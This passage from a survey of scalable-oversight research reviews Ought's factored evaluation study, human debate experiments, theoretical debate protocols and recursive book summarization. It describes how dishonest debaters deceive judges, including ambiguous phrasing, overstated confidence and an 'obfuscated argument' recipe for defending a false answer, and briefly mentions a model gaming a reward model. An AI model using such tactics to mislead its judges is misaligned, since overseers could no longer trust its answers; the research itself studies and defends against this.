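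Condorcet's theorem and the later work on shared evidence are a modest example of how theory can help with these experiments. They show that to predict whether more judges will help, an experimenter has to know how often judges go wrong on the same steps, as well as their average error rate. Ought's data included several judgments on every step and could have provided an estimate of how often judges shared errors. The theory does not establish whether people can judge arguments in pieces.

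If many mistakes come from the evidence, improving what judges see should help more than adding judges. Ought proposed letting rebutters make claims instead of only quoting. The rebutter of the argument about China could then have written that none of the subclaims links the reviewer's excitement to politics. Experiments with language models give this idea some support. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. The best of 14 models averaged 71 out of 100. Three models studied more closely did considerably better when a marker showed where each gap was. Ought's judges had a harder task, because they never saw the original.

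A rebutter who can explain can also mislead, so someone has to check the rebuttals. Ought suggested giving each rebuttal its own supporting quotations and rebuttal, which would make the trees larger again. This would also help only if the rebutter can identify the flaw, and some arguments in later debates had flaws that nobody could find.

### The flaws Ought listed

Ought published a long list of the study's weaknesses alongside the results. It did not think the results applied to claims in general. Each expert wrote both the root claim and the argument for it, and Ought had asked the experts to choose claims that a depth-2 tree supports best. The experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for. Because the trees were small, the claims also had to stay close to what the reviews said.

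Ought took some comfort from the mixed results, which suggested that it had not happened to choose an especially convenient set of claims. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the results more encouraging. If judges struggle with claims that experts chose to suit the method, they will probably struggle more with other claims.

Ought also worried that experts might be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones. If so, the judges may have been detecting clumsy arguments, and would do less well against a skilled deceiver. This matters for the trust claim because a model trained on the judges' choices would have practised on them. The people who wrote the false claims had not, and about a third of those claims still got through at the settings Ought used to study mistakes.

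The ground truth was sometimes doubtful too. On a second look, Ought found that three of the false root claims the judges had accepted were not necessarily false, and that five of the claims they had rejected were ambiguous in truth value. These were 8 of the 21 errors it examined, so the judges may have done somewhat better than they scored. Ought recommended having several people check each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it.

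Other flaws concerned how Ought ran the experiment. It changed the judges' instructions slightly in response to participants' questions, though it doubted that this made much difference. Many participants judged more than one step of the same tree and may have remembered something useful from an earlier one. Ought tried to prevent this through scheduling, asked participants whether it had happened, and threw out the judgments they reported as affected. Any cases it missed would probably make the method look better than it is, since those judges would know more than their own step.

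Ought thought the wide disagreement between judges might mean that the task was unclear. It considered starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Arithmetic would avoid the problems with tone and context, and leave no doubt about which claims are true. But it would also be a much less realistic test than the reviews, so good results would mainly show that people can follow the procedure.

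### No evidence that depth helps

The study's most important gap is that, as Ought acknowledged, its results don't show a significant difference between trees of depth 1 and depth 2. A depth-1 tree involves hardly any factored cognition, because each judge reads some quotations and gives a verdict on the whole claim. For amplification to work, adding layers has to let people settle claims they could not settle in one step.

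At depth 2, participants accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1, with different settings and a slightly different set of trees. An experimenter would need more than a thousand separate claims at each depth to have a good chance of confirming a difference in accuracy this small. The comparison also favored depth 2. Some depth-2 judges could read up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges could read only 400, although part of the extra text was boilerplate. The experts had picked claims to suit depth-2 trees, and participants made more than four times as many judgments on those trees. Given these advantages, a second layer that helped on texts this short should have produced a clear gain.

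The reviews may have been too easy to reveal the benefit. A few well-chosen quotations can represent much of a one-page review, but not a shelf of books. Ought considered that depths 1 and 2 might be too similar, and that a useful comparison might need a much deeper tree. But errors add up as trees grow, so judges would have to be most reliable in the experiments where depth might matter most. Ought had planned to get robust guarantees from single-layer trees before building on them, but at depth 1 the judges rejected 16 of 25 true claims even with the most favourable settings.

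Ought hoped that people with no knowledge of a subject could eventually spot-check complex arguments by specialists. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) presented the study as a way to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. Commenting on the update, the researcher Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about.

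## Human debates and the formal work they prompted, 2018 to 2026

In debate, a method that three OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, the judge always follows a single branch of the tree. Ought sometimes did the same to save time. OpenAI tested debate with people while Ought was running its own experiments, and found a problem that also affects amplification. Theorists have since proposed ways around it.

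### One path through the argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Each system answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

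Debate and amplification both break a question into smaller ones, but debate follows only one path through the resulting tree. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, compared the two methods on the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of a travel decision. Amplification would hand out parts of the decision as separate tasks, whereas in debate two models each propose a destination and criticize the other's choice. The judge hears only the criticisms that the debaters consider decisive. If both debaters are good at finding the weakest point in the other's case, the path they follow is evidence of how the rest of the tree would have turned out.

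Irving and colleagues used counting prime numbers as an example. There are eight primes up to 20, but suppose a dishonest debater claims there are nine, with five up to 10 and four above. The honest debater knows that the only primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so they challenge the first figure. The dishonest debater then claims three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and the honest debater challenges the second figure. Eventually the dishonest debater has to call a single number prime, such as 9, and the judge can check that it isn't. For the primes up to a billion, this takes about 30 challenges, and the judge only has to add up the figures and test one number.

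Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For any such problem, there is a fast judge for whom the best possible play leads to the right answer, in a debate whose length is limited in the same way. A fast judge who only checks a proposed solution, without a debate, can settle only problems in NP.

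The judge in this theorem is an algorithm that makes no mistakes, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and left the question of whether debate works with people to experiments. The unlimited computing power matters a great deal because an honest debater who can't count the primes in a given range has to guess where the lie is.

### Why test people first

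Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* sets a demanding standard for debate experiments in which people play the part of the AI systems. Honesty must be the winning strategy, even against skilled liars. The questions must also have plausible wrong answers and involve some facts that the judge can check. The full argument must be too long to fit into the debate, because otherwise no opponent is needed to pick out the important part.

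They worried most that experiments would make a method look better than it is. They also expected alignment to get harder as AI systems improved, so they thought a failure in experiments with people might be easier to believe than a success.

In informal trials, two experts, one honest and one lying, debated a question from theoretical computer science before a judge who didn't know the field. In one debate, even the judge who watched live believed the liar. This judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it, including several people who saw only the transcript, identified the honest debater.

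### Rules for dishonest debaters

OpenAI began a larger project in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require careful understanding but little mathematics. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. Judges had at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide, and the target was for them to be right more than 90 percent of the time.

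At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. Even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear advantage that they could see without a statistical comparison, so they kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found ways to win:

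| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoided questions and steered away from weak points | Debaters list separate claims and objections, and the next round is about only one of them |
| Used a phrase with two meanings | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | Debaters can also argue about whether the claims support the answer |
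| Returned to the same question again and again | A debater has to pay points to choose the topic of the next round |
| Overstated how certain a claim was | Scores depend on the accuracy of the stated probabilities |

The rule about copies, called cross-examination, is the least obvious. Suppose the dishonest debater in the prime-number example had said there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the claim is true but the debater has counted 5 twice, and if it excludes 5, the claim is false. Without cross-examination, the debater can wait to see which part the opponent challenges and then choose the convenient meaning. A copy from earlier in the debate doesn't know what the opponent will challenge, so it can't choose a meaning to fit the challenge.

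Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes, such as having a teammate answer the question after reading only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate beyond PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, although that proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

The scoring rule dealt with a subtler problem, which is that rewarding the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome can favor overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the honest debater gives that figure while the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. The dishonest debater would then win 98 percent of the time.

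The researchers also had to screen the judges, because paid online workers were often careless. They accepted people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them attentive judges who still needed help with the physics, but it makes the experiments weak evidence of how an average person would judge.

### A flaw that neither side can find

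In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a tactic that none of these rules stopped, which they called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument in which very few steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones.

Their simplest example uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. To support this, they split the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges that seem equally likely to contain it, and claim that neither does.

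Both debaters know that one of the two claims is false, but the honest debater has to guess which one to challenge. If the guess is wrong, the rest of the debate is about a range that contains no factor, so everything the dishonest debater says about it is true. If the guess is right, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and the honest debater has to guess again. Even if ten rounds were enough to reach a range the judge could check, the honest debater would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right every time. A number this large would need about a thousand rounds.

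The judge could instead accept the honest debater's statement that there must be a mistake somewhere, but then dishonest debaters could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one. Checking a few steps at random doesn't help much, because if one step in 1,024 is wrong, the judge has to check 512 to have an even chance of finding it. Under the first rule, dishonest debaters can win with arguments whose flaws are hidden, so the honest side loses under either rule.

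Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, while a mistake in the short proof behind the standard test should be easy to find. The physics debates were more worrying because honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. Two honest arguments that they had written out less than halfway already contained around 30 claims each, and a mistake in any one of many claims could make the whole argument fail. Judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

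They also gave a general recipe. To defend a false answer F, choose a related claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

(1) A

(2) If A, then F

If A is true, the second statement is false. If A is false, the first statement is false, but in formal logic the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. So exactly one statement is false, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each statement again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, one of which is false.

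Amplification has the same weakness. Barnes explained in a comment that it arises when a decomposition contains questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Viewed from the top, such a tree can reach a wrong answer and still look the same as a sound tree that reaches the right one, and people can't always tell the two apart without expanding the whole tree. Giving rebutters more freedom, as Ought had proposed, would not be enough to solve this problem.

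Irving and others had raised the underlying difficulty years earlier. The human debates added evidence that it is common, since the researchers thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. But they supported this claim with examples instead of win rates. When a commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes answered that the team had not tested this systematically. Some of the flaws might therefore be easier to find than the team believed.

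### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided obfuscated arguments by having one debater write out every step. The other debater points to a step that seems wrong, and the judge checks only that one. An honest debater can win without much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

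In one of their examples, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. When it excludes a study, it might predict that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second model disputes this, raters look at that study alone, and the first model wins if close to three-quarters of them find such a flaw.

The theorems require a complete argument that people could check step by step and that the debaters have time to write out. The debaters also have to predict human judgment very accurately. People's answers may vary, but the judgment that the debate relies on must not be wrong about whole categories of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if it is.

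When people's answers vary, the conclusion also must not depend too much on small differences in judgment. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final verdict must change by less than Kε for some fixed number K. The number of judgments required grows with K². In an argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, K can be around 1,000, in which case the method saves nothing over checking every step.

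Even when K is 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, a number that is "constant" only in that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this theorem with the proof assistant Lean, so the doubts are about its conditions and practicality rather than its proof.

The first condition is hardest to satisfy when experts rely on concepts that ordinary people lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained in 2024 that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long to write out, even if the AI's own version is short. The debaters can then explore only part of the long version, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

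### Giving odds instead of finding the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting up arguments but gave the second debater an easier job. The first debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses one of these claims for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover gains points for correctly saying that a probability is too high or too low.

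In the example of the 617-digit number, the estimator can say that exactly one of the two ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. A prover that can't find the factor can't improve on these odds, so on average it gains nothing by challenging them, and the estimator can win without finding the flaw.

The theorem has two parts. The first is that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average gains low using only moderately more computation, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. But the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims the prover makes at each step, so the prover may make only a few at a time.

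Second, an honest prover can win if it can correctly answer every question in its own decomposition and the decomposition is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten parts that all have to be true has a ρ of 10. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, so it shrinks as ρ grows. With ρ = 4, it is 1/256 for three levels and less than one four-millionth for ten, although the final round alone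 can change the score by as much as 1. Such a small advantage might be hard to detect in an actual training run.

If a true argument is too delicate, the honest prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their procedure can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. They expect stability to hold in fields such as science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. This is plausible for the drug studies, but the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out look more like delicate ones.

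Nobody seems to have measured how often real questions meet either condition. Experimenters could measure both without an AI system by asking experts to write out arguments for questions with known answers. They could check whether the experts can answer every smaller question, then change a few of those answers at random and see how often the conclusion changes.

This exchange between experiment and theory is a better model for research on amplification than doing either one first. The 2018 theorem's assumption about computing power was explicit, but debates between people were needed to show how easily a liar could exploit the gap between that assumption and reality. Experimenters then learned from the 2025 theorem what to measure, which they could not have learned from more failed debates. The mathematics of the repair also needed checking, because the definition of stability in an early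 version caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

Later theoretical work still depends on facts about people. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the checker in such proofs is an algorithm that consults people only a few times. In practice, a person may carry out the checks and make mistakes. The paper's own guarantees therefore depend on two rates that have to come from each application: how often a check lets a false claim through and how often people perform the check incorrectly.

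### Judges who had not read the text

Tests with human judges since 2020 have mostly used simpler forms of debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges difficult questions about long texts they had not fully read, along with one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did adding a second turn in which each side could respond to the other.

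Debate worked much better in a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues. According to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges could not read. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates. Many mistakes in the consultancies happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence, which is harder to do when an opponent can point to it.

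These judges did better than those in the 2022 experiments, but the debaters were more skilled and the debates were longer, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference. Their 84 percent accuracy was also below the 90 percent OpenAI had wanted. All the questions were about stories, where a short quotation can often settle a dispute, so the study provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

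In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life. There was no hidden text, and the debates had three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 human participants were not experts, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in the basic debate condition but changed little with consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

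The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. The judges began below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a debate that merely made them unsure would also have improved their score. Someone who tossed a coin for all 92 answers would get at least 53 right about 9 percent of the time.

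Voting helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Confidence was also a useful signal, since 75 percent of judges who were at least 85 percent confident after the debate were right, but these judges made up only about 28 percent of the sample.

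These results support the idea that debate can help people who know less than the debaters. The results don't yet meet Irving and Askell's standard, because Carro and colleagues did not train the models to win. The researchers had to instruct each model to keep to its assigned position, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards agreement. A model trained against the same judges might find much better ways to lie.

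## Summarizing whole books in pieces, 2021 to 2026

In debates, judges choose between answers that somebody else has worked out. In 2021 OpenAI returned to splitting up the work of producing an answer, this time using a language model to summarize novels. A novel is easy to cut into pieces, and experimenters can check a summary by paying people to read the book. Crowd-work researchers had already tried something similar with human workers.

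### Crowds that saw a few scenes each

Verroios and Bernstein (2014), in *Context Trees*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to pick out the most important scenes in a short story and a film, although each worker saw only a small part. The story, Barbara D'Amato's "Hard Feelings", shows why this is difficult. Two police officers find a man on the floor of a burning flat. He feels cold and dead to one of them, but the other remembers him as warm, so their superiors suspect them of leaving him to die. He was in fact dead, but the first officer had just been touching a hot wall, and the second had been packing snow onto another man's burns. A worker who reads only the snow scene can't know that the snow matters.

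Verroios and Bernstein cut the 4,193-word story into 29 scenes and the 104-minute film into 30. Workers first passed information up a tree. Those at the bottom read four scenes of the story, about 580 words, and wrote a summary. Those at the next level read several summaries of each of three groups of scenes, voted for the best one for each group, and wrote a summary that covered all three groups. Four people did each job.

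A second set of workers then read from the top down, starting with the summary of the whole story and continuing through the summaries that led to one particular group of scenes. They named the most important event in each scene and rated it from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that no scene could rank above the part of the story it belonged to.

Four experienced reviewers who had watched or read the whole work supplied the ground truth. For short lists of up to eight film scenes, the tree's choices matched the reviewers' three to four times as often as those of workers who had rated four scenes with no other information. The tree also did almost as well as workers who had watched the whole film. When each method picked six scenes, the difference between the tree and these workers was not statistically significant, but people who had read the whole story did significantly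 better than the tree on the story. Three of the tree's top five story scenes were also in the reviewers' top five, including the scene with the snow.

This is a better result than Ought got from Relay or Mosaic, and it supports the capability claim for one kind of task. But the workers had an easier job than Ought's participants. The researchers designed the tree and supplied standard names for the main characters, and a slightly wrong rating does little harm when three other people rate the same scene. The story would also take one person less than 20 minutes to read. Running the tree cost $70 for the story and $210 for the film, while paying the same kind of workers to take in the whole work cost $40 and $80.

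The downward phase mattered only for the film. Workers who saw the summary of the whole story, without the levels in between, rated the story's scenes almost as well as workers did with the full tree. This did not work for the film because its summary left out too much.

### From 200 passages to one summary

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to summarize whole books. Christiano was one of the team's two managers. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. This was a real limit of the model, unlike the context limits Ought had imposed artificially.

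A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, where possible at a chapter break or a gap in the text. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model condensed each group to at most 192 tokens. At higher levels, the model condensed groups of up to eight summaries to at most 384 tokens each. An average book produced about 200 passages, 20 second-level summaries and three third-level summaries, which the model combined into one.

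Passages from the middle of a book make little sense without what came before, so the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* follows *Romeo and Juliet* through the tree:

| Stage | Number of texts | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| The play | 1 | 25,433 |
| Summaries of passages | 72 | 5,809 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 |
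| Final summary | 1 | 116 |

The passages averaged about 350 words and their first summaries about 80. The final summary has one word for every 219 in the play. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the works in its public samples were in GPT-3's original training data. The example therefore shows how the text shrinks, but not how well the model handles an unfamiliar book.

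### Labellers who judged one step at a time

OpenAI's paid labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Then they compared pairs of its summaries of the same text and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the first model to score well with the second, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it had learned by imitation.

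At the bottom of the tree, labellers saw a passage of the book and some summaries of earlier passages. Higher up, they saw only the summaries that the model had to condense and earlier summaries from the same level. They judged whether each summary covered the important points, was accurate and made sense. They compared it with the text they were shown, so above the bottom level they did not check it against the book itself.

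Summarizing books in pieces saved a great deal of time. A labeller needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage, then four minutes to write a summary or one and a half minutes to compare two summaries. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took more than an hour on top of that. In the time it took to collect 100,000 small summaries and comparisons, labellers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

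Once the model could write a passable summary, comparisons were also a better use of labellers' time than written summaries. On single passages, a smaller model did better when trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons than when trained on 20,000 written summaries, and each comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary. This supports one of Ought's reasons for turning to evaluation, that judges' choices can train a model better than examples can. Reinforcement learning at one point led the model to strongly favour summaries that began by saying that some character "reflects". This was harmless, but it is a small example of a model learning whatever scores well.

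The study used more of Christiano's loop than his 2018 puzzle experiments, in which an algorithm replaced the person. An algorithm still split up the books, but people judged the summaries, and the model's own earlier summaries helped them judge summaries of passages they didn't have time to read. Wu and colleagues left out the last step, training a single model to summarize a book directly, because that model would have had to take in a whole book at once.

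Judging each step only against its immediate input seriously weakens the trust claim. If the summary of one passage names the wrong murderer, the summary above it will repeat the mistake, and a labeller who has only the lower summaries will mark it as accurate. The final summary can then be false even if everyone working above that passage does their job well. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text when the summaries seemed confused, but GPT-3's short context and the extra work made this impractical.

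### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the main test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the model's summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. The two labellers agreed nearly 80 percent of the time about which of the model's summaries was better.

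Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6, a score OpenAI described as similar to that of the average summary written by a person. Just over 15 percent got a 5, so roughly four in five scored below 5. On average, the model did much worse than people.

Summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that built up from level to level, the same problem Christiano's team had with the 2018 puzzles.

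More surprisingly, feedback from the upper levels made little difference. A version of the model trained only on the opening dozen or so passages of each book and the first summary above them did about as well on whole books as versions trained on every level. The last version trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

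Encouragingly, a model that learned from easily checked pieces could do a much larger job without further help. But summarizing summaries is nearly the same task as summarizing passages. By contrast, designing a transit system requires weighing costs against convenience at the top level, which is a different skill from looking up the price of a tunnel. The study gives little evidence that people's judgements at the upper levels would teach a model such skills.

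### Mistakes that came from the cutting

The model summarized one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks the heroine for her hand, as a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage. A person given the same few hundred words might well have made the same mistake.

Wu and colleagues expected more trouble with details whose importance emerges later, as in a mystery, and worried about themes that build slowly. A novelist may show growing resentment through dozens of small remarks, none of which deserves a place in a chapter summary, so the summary of the whole book leaves the resentment out. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with film critics who never stated their opinion in one quotable line.

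Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. It also struggled with flashbacks and often missed the point of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. The model did better on non-fiction. Six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and all six ranked in the top eleven by average rating, including the top two. This may be because understanding a chapter of history or argument depends less on remembering earlier chapters.

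The tree at least makes such mistakes easy to trace. Someone who doubts the marriage proposal can follow it down to the passage where it entered, but nothing in the final summary gives them a reason to doubt it.

Verroios and Bernstein's downward phase suggests a partial remedy, because a worker who knows the ending can reread an early scene. Wu and colleagues passed summaries upward and forward through the book but never passed them back down. A second reading with the chapter summary would probably have corrected the account of the marriage proposal. It would have helped less with the resentment, because someone would have to suspect that theme before asking readers to look for it in each passage.

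The study is good evidence that people can train a model on a long task through small judgements that take no more effort when the book is longer. It tests little of what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about. A program chose the decomposition, so neither the model nor the labellers had to. Any labeller could understand any passage, and nobody involved was trying to get a false summary accepted. The final ratings also came from people who had read the books, a check that will not be available for the tasks amplification is meant for.

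### Merging, updating and reading straight through

Two years later, stronger models could summarize whole books from written instructions, without special training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods. In merging, the model summarizes passages and then combines the summaries, as in the 2021 study. In updating, the model reads the book in order and revises one running summary after each passage. Chang and colleagues used 100 newly published books to make it unlikely that the models had already learned what happens in them. That is a real risk with older books, since Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-3 could answer many questions about well-known stories without a summary.

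Four proofreaders who read GPT-4's summaries marked 840 confusing places in those made by updating and 353 in those made by merging, even though updating seems better suited to a novel because the model always has a summary of the story so far. The most common fault in both was mentioning a person or thing without explaining who or what it was. Chang and colleagues thought updating did worse because the model has to choose what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary at each step, whereas merging only requires it to condense what it is given.

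The difference in coherence between updating and merging nearly disappeared when the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 2 passages of 88,000 tokens instead of 2,048. They scored coherence as the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found nothing confusing. The score for updating rose from 78.6 to 90.9, while the score for merging barely changed, from 91.1 to 90.3. With longer passages, the model revises the summary far fewer times, so it has fewer chances to spoil it.

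None of these scores measures whether the summaries are accurate, because the proofreaders and GPT-4 judged them without the books. With the long passages, Claude 2's summary of a family saga read smoothly but left out the entire first generation and named the wrong woman as one character's mother. A judge who sees only the summary can notice when something is unexplained, but can't tell when a fluent explanation is false.

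Checking whether a book summary is accurate requires people who have read the book. For *FABLES* (2024), annotators who had already read the books checked summaries claim by claim and gave evidence from the text. The researchers could get a second reader's opinion on only 115 claims from two books, because finding several people who have read the same book is hard and expensive. Careful readers also miss errors. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), the study's three researchers found 19 unfaithful story summaries that hired annotators had passed, but missed 11 inconsistencies that the annotators had caught. Even the outside check that Wu and colleagues relied on is therefore less reliable than it seems.

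By 2025 some models could take in a whole novel at once. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared this with merging on 194 recent books, using Meta's Llama 3.1. The merging methods worked with 8,000 tokens at a time. The table gives results for the larger version of the model, with 70 billion parameters. The first score measures how far the facts in a summary match those in an expert's summary, and the second how consistent it is with the book, according to an automatic test:

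| Method | Match with expert summary | Consistency with book |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole text | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Merging summaries | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Merging summaries with key sentences from the book | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Merging key sentences alone | 23.5 | 59.7 |

Merging captured more of what the experts thought important, but its summaries were no more faithful to the books. The comparison is slightly unfair to the single reading, because Llama could take in at most 128,000 tokens and the books averaged about 133,000, so many were cut off before the end.

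The last two rows bear on what each level of a tree should pass to the level above. Summaries with supporting quotations worked best, and quotations alone worked worst because they filled the available space with dialogue and description. Ought's trees used a similar mixture in 2020, with subclaims supported by quotations.

Ou and Lapata also checked by hand the claims in five summaries of one novel. In the summary made by merging with key sentences, 72.7 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1 percent for plain merging and 60 percent for the single reading. The first two percentages would fit summaries of 22 claims each, which would make the improvement three claims. A proper test would need many more books, but they cite a cost of $200 to $250 a book for this kind of checking, not counting the time spent reading the book.

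Researchers still treat splitting books into passages as a standard way to summarize them. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses both merging and updating, with passages as short as 2,048 tokens.

### When pieces beat one long reading

These results leave open when splitting a text should help. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, proposed an answer that separates three sources of error. In their arrangement, several workers each read one piece and write notes, and a manager combines the notes into an answer. The share of the ideal score that the whole arrangement achieves is

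ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_manager × ρ_workers

The first factor, ρ_task, is the best possible manager's score with perfect notes, as a share of the ideal score. It falls below 1 when the answer depends on connections that no set of separate notes can capture. The second factor is the real manager's score divided by the best possible manager's score when both have perfect notes. The third is the real manager's score with the workers' actual notes divided by its score with perfect ones. If the factors are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system achieves about 68 percent of the ideal score. The formula is true by definition because the intermediate scores cancel.

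Separating the factors is useful because each calls for a different remedy. Better instructions can sometimes raise ρ_task, but better workers cannot. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker has 3, 9 and 12 while another has 5, 7 and 20. The answer is 5. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in their own piece, the manager receives 9 and 7 and cannot find the answer. If each reports the two smallest, the manager receives 3, 9, 5 and 7 and can find it. Xu and colleagues had a language model write such instructions from the original question, which gave clearly better results than repeating the question to every worker.

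To compare splitting with a single reading, Xu and colleagues define loss as −log ρ, so that losses from the three sources add up. They assume that the loss from a single reading grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, because models become less accurate on long inputs. They also assume that the loss from splitting grows at most linearly, because each extra piece adds only a limited amount of error. Under these assumptions, splitting must have the lower loss beyond some length.

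As an illustration, let T be the length in thousands of tokens, and suppose the loss is T²/10,000 for a single reading and T/200 for splitting:

| Length in tokens | Score kept by a single reading | Score kept by splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 78% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 200,000 | 2% | 37% |

A single reading works better for short texts, and splitting works better above 50,000 tokens, though splitting also gets steadily worse as texts get longer. The theorem shows which method loses less, but that method can still give poor answers.

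Xu and colleagues tested the idea on texts of 128,000 tokens. The table shows scores between 0 and 1 for two models from 2024. For splitting, it gives the best result among several sizes of piece:

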